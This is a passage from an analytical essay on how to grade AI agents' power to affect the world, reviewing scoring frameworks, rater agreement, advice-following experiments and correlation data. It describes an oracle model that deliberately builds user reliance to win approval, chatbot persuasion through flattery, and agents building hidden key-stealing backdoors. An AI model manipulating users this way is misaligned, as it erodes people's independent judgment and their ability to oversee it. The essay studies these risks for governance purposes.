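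Cihon and colleagues count impact as autonomy because they are interested in "decision autonomy", the ability to implement decisions without human oversight. They also point to other fields that grade autonomy partly by environment. The standard levels for self-driving cars, for example, depend on where a car can drive as well as on who takes over when it fails. But the analogy is imperfect because software agents differ enormously in how much harm they can do. Every car on the road can kill somebody, so the driving levels have little need to separate cars by potential harm.

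Their two impact attributes also leave out part of an agent's impact. By default, an agent in a Docker container can still reach the internet, so the container protects the developer's computer better than it protects the owner of a website the agent visits. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that using an agent in a critical setting increases its impact, but they score only the software's configuration, so a hospital and a hobbyist with the same settings would get the same scores.

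The action levels raise a similar problem. An agent whose only tool transfers money ranks in the middle because the tool is preset, while an agent that runs code to draw charts ranks at the top. One argument for this order is that an agent that can run any code might also find a way to transfer money. Whether it could depends on which accounts and passwords it can reach, and the action score does not cover that access.

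Cihon and colleagues tried the method on ten AutoGen applications. Five were the most popular projects that depended on AutoGen, measured by GitHub stars, and the researchers chose the other five for their significance. Three researchers scored each application and then agreed on a consensus. Eight of the ten got the highest score for actions, and seven got the highest for environment.

Two of the applications show why it is awkward to treat impact as part of autonomy. GPT-Academic scored high on both impact attributes but always consults a person. AutoTx scored in the middle on both and never consults one, so it is the more autonomous of the two in the ordinary sense of the word. Cihon and colleagues don't add up the five attributes, but if lower, middle and higher counted as 1, 2 and 3, GPT-Academic would total 12 and AutoTx 11, which would rank GPT-Academic as slightly more autonomous.

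Limiting an agent's reach also requires different changes from limiting its independence. A developer could limit GPT-Academic's reach by confining it to a container, and AutoTx's independence by making it ask for input.

### How well did the raters agree?

Cihon and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often several raters agree with how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The three raters reached 0.64 across all the attributes, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial. By attribute, kappa was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for the human in the loop, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions.

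The low figure for actions may partly reflect the choice of applications. If $p_o$ is the share of pairs of ratings that agree and $p_e$ is the share that would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

In the consensus scores for actions, 80% of the applications were at the highest level and 20% in the middle. If the raters' individual scores had the same proportions, chance alone would produce agreement of $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. A kappa of 0.30 would then mean that the raters agreed about 78% of the time. The same calculation for environment gives about 82%. The raters may therefore have agreed on actions nearly as often as on environment, with kappa much lower for actions mainly because so many applications were at the highest level.

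This makes the raters look better, but it gives little support to the action score. When nearly every application scores high, a study can't show whether people can reliably tell powerful agents from weak ones. Ten applications are also too few for precise estimates.

The figure still matters for grading efficacy, because the action attribute resembles the "level of control" in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix. Cihon's raters chose among only three levels, and they had a list of settings to check and the full source code. Assessors using the efficacy matrix must judge whether changes are "substantial" or merely "local", often without seeing any code, so there is no obvious reason to expect better agreement among them.

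Cihon and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to how developers build agents. A developer can write custom tools or add a second framework, so an agent's possible actions are not all listed in one place. The environment was hard to score for a similar reason, because a call to another system can extend an agent's reach beyond its apparent limits. An assessor could reduce this problem by listing all the agent's tools and then grading each one.

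Stein, who co-led the AutoGen study, graded individual tools in the 2026 study of the Model Context Protocol. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools, and human experts checked samples of its work. Fourteen experts each labelled 100 tools by whether they perceive, reason or act, and matched the model 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.7. Six experts judged whether groups of tools open up a constrained or an unconstrained environment, and matched the model 72% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.3.

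These results aren't directly comparable with the AutoGen figures, because the experts graded different things and Stein's "environment" doesn't refer to containers. But they suggest that agreement depends heavily on how concrete the question is. It is fairly easy to tell whether a tool sends an email or only reads one, but harder to judge how open an environment is. The efficacy matrix requires judgements at least as broad as the latter.

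### How far has the field converged?

Stein's later work also separated impact from autonomy. In 2025, Stein and Cihon's team counted an agent's available tools towards its autonomy. The 2026 study instead describes an agent by its autonomy, its goal complexity and its "action space", the set of actions that its tools allow.

Stein's account of the action space includes a measure of stakes, which the AutoGen scores lacked. It uses a US survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances. Stein matches each tool to an occupation that it supports and calls the tool high-stakes if the occupation scores above 75 out of 100. Most frameworks use only adjectives. Stein's measure provides a number, but it describes the occupation rather than the tool, so a harmless tool for a consequential job could score higher than a dangerous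 tool for a routine one.

A survey of deployed agents made a similar shift between two editions. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) selected agents using Chan and colleagues' four characteristics. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also drew on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel and on Feng's levels of autonomy. It required autonomy, goal complexity, generality and "environmental interaction", meaning substantial changes made through tools. In practice, an agent met this last requirement if it had write access to a computer and could choose its own tools.

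The test is pass or fail, and all 30 agents in the new edition pass, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Staufer and colleagues record each agent's range of autonomy levels but have no matching scale for what it can change. Their "impact criteria" use "impact" in a different sense. An agent can qualify through 10,000 online searches, for instance, or a developer worth at least $1 billion. These figures help identify important products, but a popular agent may have less power to act than an obscure one that runs a factory.

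Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents*, come closer to efficacy with "impact potential", the scope and scale of the consequences of an agent's actions. They treat it as separate from autonomy, decision-making complexity and adaptability. An agent that manages a city's traffic has high impact potential because it affects millions of commuters. But they also say impact potential reflects an agent's ability to balance short-term objectives with long-term priorities, which combines how much an agent can change with how well it chooses. A traffic agent that ignored ambulances would be worse at balancing priorities, but its decisions would affect just as many people.

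The label "environmental interaction" is now common. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) attributes it to more than a dozen authors and teams, while it credits "temporal coherence", consistent operation over time, to Bent alone. But the shared definition of environmental interaction is about an agent's ability to detect and adapt to changes in its environment. A weather app that adjusts its forecasts would score well on that definition even though it has no effect on the weather.

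Lassiter and Bent's September 2026 compendium gives the best recent picture of what researchers measure. It collects tests and metrics under Bent's five dimensions. For environmental interaction, it covers agent architecture, navigation, tool use, spatial analysis, consistency and robustness. One navigation metric rewards an agent for reaching its destination by a short route. If the shortest path is 10 metres and the agent succeeds after travelling 20, it gets 0.5 for that attempt. A tool-use metric gives +1 for the best choice of tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool. Correctly choosing a tool that deletes a database earns the same +1 as correctly choosing one that searches it.

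The compendium includes measures of harm but classifies them under autonomy. One measure of risk multiplies the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations. If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of its tasks and the average severity is 0.5 on a scale up to 1, its risk is 0.05. This is useful for comparing how agents behave in tests, but it does not measure their power, since an agent that controlled a dam would get a risk of zero if it had followed every rule so far.

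Lassiter and Bent also reproduce Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales for autonomy, generality and goal complexity, but not their scale for efficacy. The omission is typical. Researchers have largely agreed to describe agents along several dimensions, and most of their lists include autonomy and some form of goal complexity, but they have not settled on a way to grade how much an agent can change. Even this agreement comes partly from overlapping teams, since Bent worked on both the 2025 framework and the compendium, and Feng on both the autonomy levels and the newer index.

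The frameworks compare as follows:

| Framework | Name of the dimension | What the authors grade | Apart from autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Directness of impact | Absence of a person between action and effect | Mostly not |
| Shavit and colleagues | Environmental complexity | Settings in which the system can succeed | Yes, but it does not measure impact |
| Chaffer and colleagues | Impact potential | Scope and scale of consequences | Yes |
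| Cihon and colleagues | Impact | Available actions and limits on the software's environment | No |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Efficacy | Control over an environment and how consequential it is | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues | Agency | No graded levels | Yes |
| Bent | Environmental interaction | Flexibility in choosing and combining actions | Yes |
| Staufer and colleagues | Environmental interaction | Pass or fail on write access and choice of tools | Yes |
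| Stein | Action space | Type, openness, stakes and spread of tools | Yes |
| Lassiter and Bent | Environmental interaction | Skill and reliability in an environment | Yes, but measures of harm fall under autonomy |

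## Does efficacy mean possible or actual effects, and do effects through people count?

An efficacy score can describe what an agent could do or what it has already done. It can also include or exclude effects that depend on a person acting first. People often confuse these two distinctions. For example, someone might call a chatbot harmless because it only talks or because nothing has gone wrong so far, but these two reasons need different evidence.

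Potential impact means the effects an agent could have in its deployment, and realized impact means the effects it has had. An impact is mediated if it reaches the world only through a person's decision or action, and direct if it doesn't need one. The "directness of impact" in Chan and colleagues' list concerns only whether a person stands in between. Two hospital agents can illustrate all four combinations:

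| | Direct | Mediated |
|---|---|---|
| Potential | An agent that controls a drug pump could give an overdose | A diagnostic agent could recommend the wrong drug to a doctor |
| Realized | The pump agent has given a patient an overdose | The doctor has prescribed the wrong drug on the agent's advice |

### Three readings of potential impact

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the values in their matrix as levels of "potential impact", but their wording supports three readings of that phrase. They want the strictest oversight for E.5 systems because these could take widespread, irreversible actions, which suggests grading an agent by the worst it could do. They also write that the matrix combines its two factors "in expectation", which suggests a probability-weighted average. And they describe causal power as "the scope of what it can do in domains that matter", which suggests grading an agent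 by the range of outcomes it could bring about.

The same agent can get different grades under these readings. For example, a shop's email assistant might answer customers' questions and have permission to write to all 50,000 people on the customer list. Its emails cost customers money only if the customers act on them, so its environment is mediated and its grade depends on its level of control.

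On the worst-case reading, the assistant sends everyone on the list false bank details for their next payment. The damage would be substantial and lasting, so the assistant would have intermediate control, graded E.3.

On the expected-effect reading, the probability of that email also matters. Suppose the assistant misleads two customers on an ordinary day, and the chance of a false email to the whole list is 1 in 10,000 each day. The expected number of misled customers per day is then

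$$2 + \frac{50{,}000}{10{,}000} = 7.$$

Seven confused customers are a local and temporary problem, so the assistant gets E.2.

The range of reachable outcomes depends on what the assessor counts. The assistant has only one kind of action, sending email, which suggests E.2. But it can send any text to any group of customers, and even one fixed message could go to any of $2^{50{,}000}$ groups, which suggests an extensive set of actions and E.3. Most of those outcomes differ only in trivial ways, such as whether one more customer gets the newsletter.

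An insurer would want to know the expected effect, but calculating it requires probabilities that are hard to estimate before the agent has run for a while. The expected effect also falls if the model becomes more careful while its permissions stay the same, so it mixes the agent's power with its behaviour. The worst case avoids both problems but may make most tool-using agents look alike. Almost any agent that can run code and reach the internet might find a password or trick an employee through a long enough chain of events, so a student's homework helper could get the same top grade as an agent that runs a bank's payments. The AutoGen scores for actions already showed some of this crowding at the top.

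The worst case would be more useful if it covered only what the agent could do with its current permissions before somebody is likely to notice. If the shop limits the assistant to 200 emails a day, the worst case falls from 50,000 misled customers to 200 a day, and the grade can reflect the change. The homework helper and the payments agent would also get different grades, because only the payments agent has access to the bank's money.

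### Why a clean record says little

Suppose the email assistant has worked for 1,000 days without sending a false email to the whole list. If the risk were 0.3% a day, the chance of such a record would be $0.997^{1000}$, or about 5%. The record is therefore good evidence that the risk is below 0.3%, but not that it is far below. At 0.3%, the expected number of misled customers would still be 150 a day, far more than the two from ordinary mistakes. The shop can't infer the worst case from the record, because the assistant can still write to everyone on the list. The record may also be a poor guide to future behaviour if the shop switches to another model or an attacker starts sending the assistant instructions.

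Records of mediated effects are even less complete, because the developer usually can't see what people do after a conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. It distinguished "disempowerment potential", where a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, from "actualized" disempowerment, where the conversation contained signs that this had happened. For example, some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

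Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Signs of actual distortion appeared in 0.048% for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. The last two rates also include conversations with only moderate potential, so dividing them by the first would not give the share of potential harm that occurred. Sharma and colleagues treat the rates of actual distortion as lower bounds, since a user who acts on bad advice may never realise it or may not return to the chat to say so.

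### Does a person in between lower efficacy?

In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix, an agent that must work through people ranks one grade below a physical agent with the same level of control. The argument for this is that people can refuse or correct what the agent proposes. Recent experiments give some idea of how often they do.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio from an AI system and could revise their own. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in the final portfolios. Of the participants, 81% revised their portfolios, typically moving about half as far as the AI suggested. They clearly filtered the advice, but the recommendation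 they happened to get still changed how much risk they took.

The quality of an argument may also matter. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. But in the pension experiment, adding a short rationale made no detectable difference.

The most striking evidence of resistance comes from *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 572 people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who talked to a chatbot first gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who talked to another person and £30.40 for those who got no advice. The differences were not statistically significant, even though participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy and convincing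 than the human advisers.

This result doesn't show that people can resist a chatbot that pushes them, because the chatbot adapted its advice to the person it was talking to. It explicitly or implicitly affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, and when it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. When the researchers asked the model for its own donation decision, it gave the charity the full £97 in all 20 attempts, but the experiment hardly tested what would happen if it argued for that amount.

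Other experiments found people more compliant. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% reported having followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of a control group that had chatted about hobbies. The rate was still above 60% for high-stakes advice. These figures are self-reported. The researchers also filtered out harmful replies, so the trial shows that people follow ordinary advice, but not whether they would follow dangerous advice.

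When an AI acts through a person, how much to discount its efficacy depends on whether the person rejects its wrong advice rather than its correct advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting AI advice. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, but about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. With one presentation, they overrode 44% of the wrong advice and 32% of the correct advice; with another, 35% and 23%. The second presentation made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at spotting its mistakes.

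Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether experience helps people ignore bad advice. Across four experiments, participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right. People can therefore learn to ignore a bad adviser if they find out quickly that it was wrong. A driver given bad directions soon finds out, but somebody given bad advice about saving for retirement may not find out for decades.

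These figures suggest that having a person in between gives modest protection. If people accept 56% to 65% of wrong advice, as in the override experiment, or 37% of a difference in advice, as in the pension experiment, the person cuts the agent's effect by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The factor could be much larger for a pharmacist who checks every dose and close to 1 for a clerk who approves hundreds of forms an hour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. A fixed discount of one grade doesn't account for this variation, so an assessor would do better to ask whether the person has the time, information and incentive to refuse.

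The discount makes even less sense when the effect is a change of mind. If an agent is trying to win votes for a candidate, the voter's decision is the outcome, not a safety check before it. Jones and colleagues found that conversations were much more persuasive than a bare statement of which answer was correct, and that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success.

### Reliance that grows with use

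Most of these experiments measured advice from a single session, but people use the same assistant for months. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models what can happen over a long relationship with an "oracle", an AI that can only answer questions. Researchers have long proposed oracles as a safe design, arguing that a person can always ignore the answer.

Oberman's main variable is $\varepsilon_t$, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice in round $t$. Take any outcome that might come next, such as the person selling their shares. Let $p_{\text{own}}$ be its probability if the person acts as they would have anyway, and $p_{\text{advice}}$ its probability if they do as the oracle's message directs. Its actual probability is then

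$$p = (1-\varepsilon_t)\,p_{\text{own}} + \varepsilon_t\,p_{\text{advice}}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ the oracle has no influence, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ it acts through the person as if it were a direct agent. In this model, mediated and direct impact therefore differ in degree rather than in kind.

Reliance itself changes according to

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t),$$

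where $\delta$ is how fast reliance fades and $\eta$ is how strongly the round's message builds it. With $\eta = 0.1$ and no fading, reliance goes from 0 to 0.10 after one such message and to 0.19 after two. In Oberman's example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions, gradually stops checking them, and a year later can't find the way alone.

The oracle's reward is the user's approval. In each round it can give the most helpful answer, or it can give a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. Building reliance loses some approval now but gains some later, because a user who relies on the oracle second-guesses it less and rates it higher. Whether this pays depends on how much the oracle's objective values the future. Let $\gamma$ be the weight on each round relative to the one before, $c$ the approval lost now, and $\alpha$ the approval gained per unit of reliance. In a relationship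 with no fixed end, building reliance pays only if

$$\gamma > \frac{c}{\alpha\eta + c(1-\delta)}.$$

In Oberman's worked example, $c = 0.1$, $\alpha = 1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and reliance doesn't fade, so the threshold is about 0.909. An oracle with $\gamma = 0.95$ is above it, but if the relationship ends after a fixed number of rounds, there may be too little time for building reliance to make up for the initial loss of reward. One reliance-building message in the first round lowers the reward by 0.1 and adds 0.01, before discounting, in every later round. The discounted gains total about 0.097 over 15 rounds, which is less than the initial loss, and about 0.102 over 16 rounds, which is more. The best strategy therefore differs between a 15-round and a 16-round relationship, although the oracle and its reward function are the same.

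Oberman uses the model to compare three safeguards:

- **A check at launch** certifies that people don't yet rely on the oracle much. This doesn't limit the eventual loss, because the oracle's messages can raise reliance afterwards.
- **A cap** keeps reliance below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversations. This limits how much control the person can lose from then on, but may leave the oracle with an incentive to build reliance up to the cap.
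- **A reset** wipes the relationship after a set number of rounds. If the period is short enough, building reliance no longer pays.

Neither a cap nor a reset undoes harm that has already happened, such as someone cashing in their pension. The general guarantee from a cap is also weak over long periods. It is informative only if the cap is below $1-\gamma$, which in the worked example would mean letting the advice steer less than 5% of the person's behaviour.

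The model also shows why good behaviour doesn't reduce potential impact. Suppose an oracle always recommends what the person would have chosen anyway. The person does as well as they would alone, so the realized harm is zero. But if $\varepsilon$ has reached 0.8 and the oracle starts giving bad advice, the person can be sure of only 20% of the value they would get alone.

These results come from a model whose parameters Oberman does not estimate from data. The evidence on its assumptions is mixed. Jones and colleagues found that reliance on chatbots started high and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes, so reliance may not need to grow from zero. But they studied only five short conversations, so they could not have seen a slow increase over months. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment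 potential, which fits the assumption that reliance can bring approval. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan. Choi and colleagues' participants often did something like this by changing their portfolios in ways the AI had not suggested.

### Small effects on many people

The efficacy matrix leaves out the number of users, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect mass deployment to cause "dramatic spikes in efficacy". This omission matters most for mediated agents, because a single chat service can advise an enormous number of people.

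Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean about 76,000 conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The 0.018% rate of actually distorted actions would mean about 18,000.

Small effects on each person can also add up to a large effect on a market or an election. Suppose a chatbot advises a million savers, each with a £50,000 pension, to move 10% of it into shares. If 37% of that advice passed through, as in the pension experiment, savers would move £1.85 billion. An agent that traded directly for one saver could move at most £50,000, but an assessor who looked only at a single user's account would rank it at least as high on the matrix as the chatbot.

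The mistakes of a million independent advisers would partly cancel out, since some would be too cautious and others too bold. A single model is more likely to err in the same direction for everyone. But a total doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A million people who each lose £1 will hardly notice, while one person who loses £1 million may be ruined. This is another reason to record the number of users beside the efficacy grade.

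### Agents that act through other agents

An agent can also work through other software. For example, a planning agent in a warehouse might have only one tool, a chat channel to the agents that drive the forklifts. If an assessor counted only the planner's own tools, the planner would seem able to do little more than send text. It doesn't fit Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's mediated category, because its effects don't pass through a person.

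Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to judge a similar chain. In the story, a user tells an AI system to make money. A language model plans to hack bank accounts and directs a separate tool-using agent through each step. Eighty participants rated how much each had caused the loss, on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, they gave the tool-using agent 78, the language model 69 and the user 25. In another experiment, an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack the accounts. Participants rated the person above 90 and the AI below 30.

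These ratings may help predict how courts or the public will assign blame, but they are a poor guide to efficacy. A person who chooses to commit a crime deserves blame for it, whatever an AI suggested. Efficacy concerns what would change if the planner sent a different message. If the forklift agents carry out every instruction, the planner can do anything they can do, and it should get at least their grade. If they reject some instructions, such as driving where people are working, their refusals lower the planner's efficacy, just as a careful human supervisor's would. An assessor could measure the reduction by sending the forklift agents unsafe instructions in a simulation and counting how many they refuse.

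## Does efficacy vary independently of autonomy, goal complexity and generality?

"Independent" can mean three things here, which height and weight illustrate. The two are conceptually independent, because one can change while the other stays fixed, as when a person gains weight without growing taller. They are not statistically independent, because taller people are heavier on average. They are not causally independent either, because growing taller makes a child heavier.

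Each meaning of independence matters for a different decision. If efficacy were conceptually tied to autonomy, scoring both would count the same thing twice. If the two were distinct but almost perfectly correlated among real agents, a regulator could measure whichever was easier to measure and infer the other. If changing one also changed the other, a developer who cut an agent's permissions might make it less autonomous without meaning to. Efficacy is mostly conceptually distinct from the other dimensions, but it is not causally independent of them. How closely they correlate among real agents is still an open question.

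### Changing one score at a time

A remotely operated surgical robot has high efficacy and almost no autonomy. It moves only when the surgeon moves the controls, which puts it at A.0 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, or A.1 if it also does one thing by itself, such as steadying the surgeon's hand. But its cuts are physical and lasting, so it would plausibly get E.4. An unattended status monitor has more autonomy but less efficacy. It may check a company's servers for months without direction, but if it can only email a technician, it gets E.2.

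Efficacy also varies independently of goal complexity and generality. A valve that shuts off the gas when it senses a leak has a very simple goal, yet it acts on a physical system. A program that plays the strategy game StarCraft has to balance gathering resources, scouting and fighting, but it affects only the game. In the published profiles, ChatGPT-3.5 is more general than Waymo's car but scores two grades lower on efficacy.

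These pairs differ in several respects at once, so a stricter test changes only efficacy. Suppose the surgeon practises with the same robot controls on a simulated patient. The robot's dependence on the surgeon, its goals and its range of tasks stay the same, but its efficacy falls from E.4 to E.2 or lower. Autonomy can also change alone, as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* showed by varying only the user's role.

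### Where the definitions overlap

Efficacy and autonomy overlap most awkwardly when a human must approve the agent's actions. If an agent controls a hospital drug pump and a new rule requires a nurse to confirm each dose, the rule lowers the agent's autonomy. It may also lower its efficacy, because the agent can no longer give a dose without the nurse. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix, the agent would then move from the physical column to the mediated one and lose a grade, although the pump and the drug are the same.

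The surgical robot avoids this problem because the surgeon acts before the machine does. The surgeon's movements are the robot's instructions, and nobody checks the robot's output before it reaches the patient. An assessor could keep the two scores separate by counting approval only under autonomy and classifying an environment as mediated only if a person has to carry out what the agent proposes. The drawback is that the efficacy grade would no longer reflect the nurse's chance to refuse.

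Efficacy also partly overlaps with generality. An agent can move from constrained to intermediate control by gaining a larger set of actions, which usually lets it do more kinds of task. A kitchen robot that can only stir becomes both more powerful and more general if someone gives it a knife and control of the oven. A stronger motor makes it more powerful by letting it lift a heavier pot, but it can still only cook.

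Autonomy and generality overlap in a similar way. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale, a system at A.1 can do a single automated task, one at A.2 a range of tasks, one at A.3 the majority and one at A.5 all of them. An agent that learned a second task could therefore rise on both scales, unless the assessor counted only tasks within the agent's job. AlphaGo's ratings of A.3 for autonomy and G.1 for generality make sense together only if the assessor counts tasks in that narrower way.

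The scores also vary less independently at the ends of their scales. An agent at GC.5 generates its own goals, while a system at A.0 can act only as its principal dictates, so no system could be both. An agent at G.5 can do every cognitive task that people can, including planning a wedding, so it could hardly be at GC.1. Efficacy is less restricted at the top, since a power-grid controller could reach E.5 while doing only one job.

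Some other frameworks tie the dimensions together much more tightly. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, measure a task's complexity by the number of its smallest meaningful steps. If $SR(k)$ is the share of tasks with $k$ steps that an agent completes successfully, and $H$ is the success rate that the user requires, then

$$\text{Autonomy} = \max\{k \mid SR(k) \geq H\}.$$

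Suppose the user requires an 80% success rate, and the agent succeeds on 95% of one-step tasks, 86% of two-step tasks and 70% of longer ones. Its autonomy is then 2. This definition helps users decide which tasks to delegate, but it makes autonomy a measure of the complexity an agent can handle, so autonomy and goal complexity can't vary independently. It can also tie autonomy to efficacy. If someone removed a tool that the two-step tasks needed, the agent's autonomy would fall even though nobody supervised it more closely.

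Staufer and colleagues connect goal complexity to tools more directly, because their index of deployed agents requires an agent to reliably make at least three tool calls on its own to meet the goal complexity criterion. A system without tools therefore fails that criterion as well as the one for environmental interaction. Cihon and colleagues, who scored the AutoGen applications, included impact in their definition of autonomy. A researcher who tested independence with any of these definitions would find some dependence regardless of which agents they studied.

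### Correlations among the published profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four profiles are enough to show how a statistical test would work, though not to carry one out. The usual measure is Pearson's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two scores have no linear relationship. If $x_i$ is a system's efficacy, $y_i$ is its score on another dimension, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages, then

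$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}.$$

AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Waymo's car score 1, 2, 3 and 4 for efficacy, which differ from the average by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Their autonomy scores of 3, 2, 3 and 4 differ from the average by 0, −1, 0 and 1. The products of these differences add up to 2, and their squares add up to 5 for efficacy and 2 for autonomy, so the correlation is $2/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.63. The table gives efficacy's correlation with each of the other three dimensions, with and without AlphaGo.

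| Correlation of efficacy with | All four systems | Without AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Goal complexity | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Generality | 0.40 | −0.87 |

Leaving out one system makes efficacy's correlation with autonomy perfect and reverses its correlation with generality. Adding one can change the results as much. If the surgical robot were added to the original four with scores of A.1 and E.4, the correlation between efficacy and autonomy would fall from 0.63 to −0.07. Even the 0.94 correlation with goal complexity is weaker evidence than it looks, because assigning the same four goal-complexity scores at random would produce it one time in twelve.

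Kasirzadeh and Gabriel chose these four systems to illustrate different profiles, so the correlation between their ratings doesn't establish anything about agents in general. Pearson's formula also treats levels as evenly spaced, but the levels on their ordinal scales aren't. Even for a random sample of four, the standard 95% interval around a correlation of 0.63 would run from about −0.84 to 0.99.

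### Larger and different samples

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) scores six systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including "cognitive autonomy", "environmental agency" and "goal formation". While a user is engaged with the system, environmental agency correlates at 0.88 with cognitive autonomy and 0.93 with goal formation. These correlations, calculated from Presgraves's scores, seem to suggest that efficacy rises with almost every other dimension.

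But environmental agency differs from efficacy. Presgraves scores every dimension on the same scale, from "dormant" to "sovereign", which measures how far a system directs itself. Claude Code and the task agent Manus both get 4 for environmental agency during a task and 0 when idle. An idle agent still has its tools, so the drop reflects initiative rather than power. Because the dimensions all measure self-direction, they are likely to rise together. Presgraves also scored all six systems alone, developed one of them, and relied mainly on public documents to score the other five.

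The index of 30 deployed agents is a larger sample, but it can't show whether the dimensions vary independently, because every agent in it had to pass a threshold on all four. The surgical robot would fail on autonomy and the status monitor on environmental interaction, so the index excludes the kinds of systems that are high on one dimension and low on another.

Agents with similar levels of autonomy can still differ in efficacy. Browser agents operate at the top two of Feng's five levels of autonomy and can click and type on almost any website. Business agents can also reach the top level once deployed, but their actions tend to be more restricted. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, can run without approval whenever a customer record changes, but it works mainly on the deploying company's own databases and tools. Staufer and colleagues describe this as a natural sandbox that limits its external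 impact. A mistake could still ruin the company's records, but it would be less likely to affect people outside the company.

Stein's study of the Model Context Protocol has the best data on efficacy and generality, although it covers tools rather than whole agents. Stein labels tools by what they do and by how open their setting is. The two labels are conceptually independent, since a single-purpose tool for sending cryptocurrency acts in a constrained setting and a search engine gathers information from an open one. But they are correlated in practice. Action tools made up 94% of downloads of tools for open environments, and Stein's overall shares imply that they made up only about 40% for constrained ones.

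Some of this association comes from what counts as a general-purpose tool. The main examples are programs that control a browser or a whole computer, which are almost by definition action tools. Stein also gave every tool on a server the same generality label and counted one installation as one use of every tool on it. The result still makes it doubtful that efficacy and generality are statistically independent among current software agents, because the tools that can be used for the most tasks also tend to be the ones that change things.

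### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest study of how risk and autonomy combine in real use. It randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' software had made through Anthropic's public API. Anthropic's model Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, using the surrounding instructions and conversation as context. The risk scale ran from 1, for actions that would do no harm if they went wrong, to 10, for actions that could cause substantial harm. The autonomy scale ran from following explicit human instructions to operating independently.

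The researchers grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged the scores in each. Five of the clusters they published show how far the two scores can diverge, and that they can also be high together:

| Action | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Checking the health of computer systems | 1.1 | 8.0 |
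| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Building hidden backdoors that steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |

When the researchers plotted all the clusters, the corner with high risk and high autonomy was "sparsely populated but not empty". Autonomy varied widely, while most actions were low-risk and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. On these ratings, you can't infer how much harm an agent's action could do from how independently the agent is acting.

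This is weaker than saying that the two are uncorrelated. A few tall people are very light, but height and weight still correlate. Anthropic's post doesn't give a correlation, and the ten clusters it lists aren't a sound basis for calculating one, because the researchers picked them for high risk or high autonomy. That leaves out clusters low on both, which would make the riskier clusters seem less autonomous even if risk and autonomy were unrelated.

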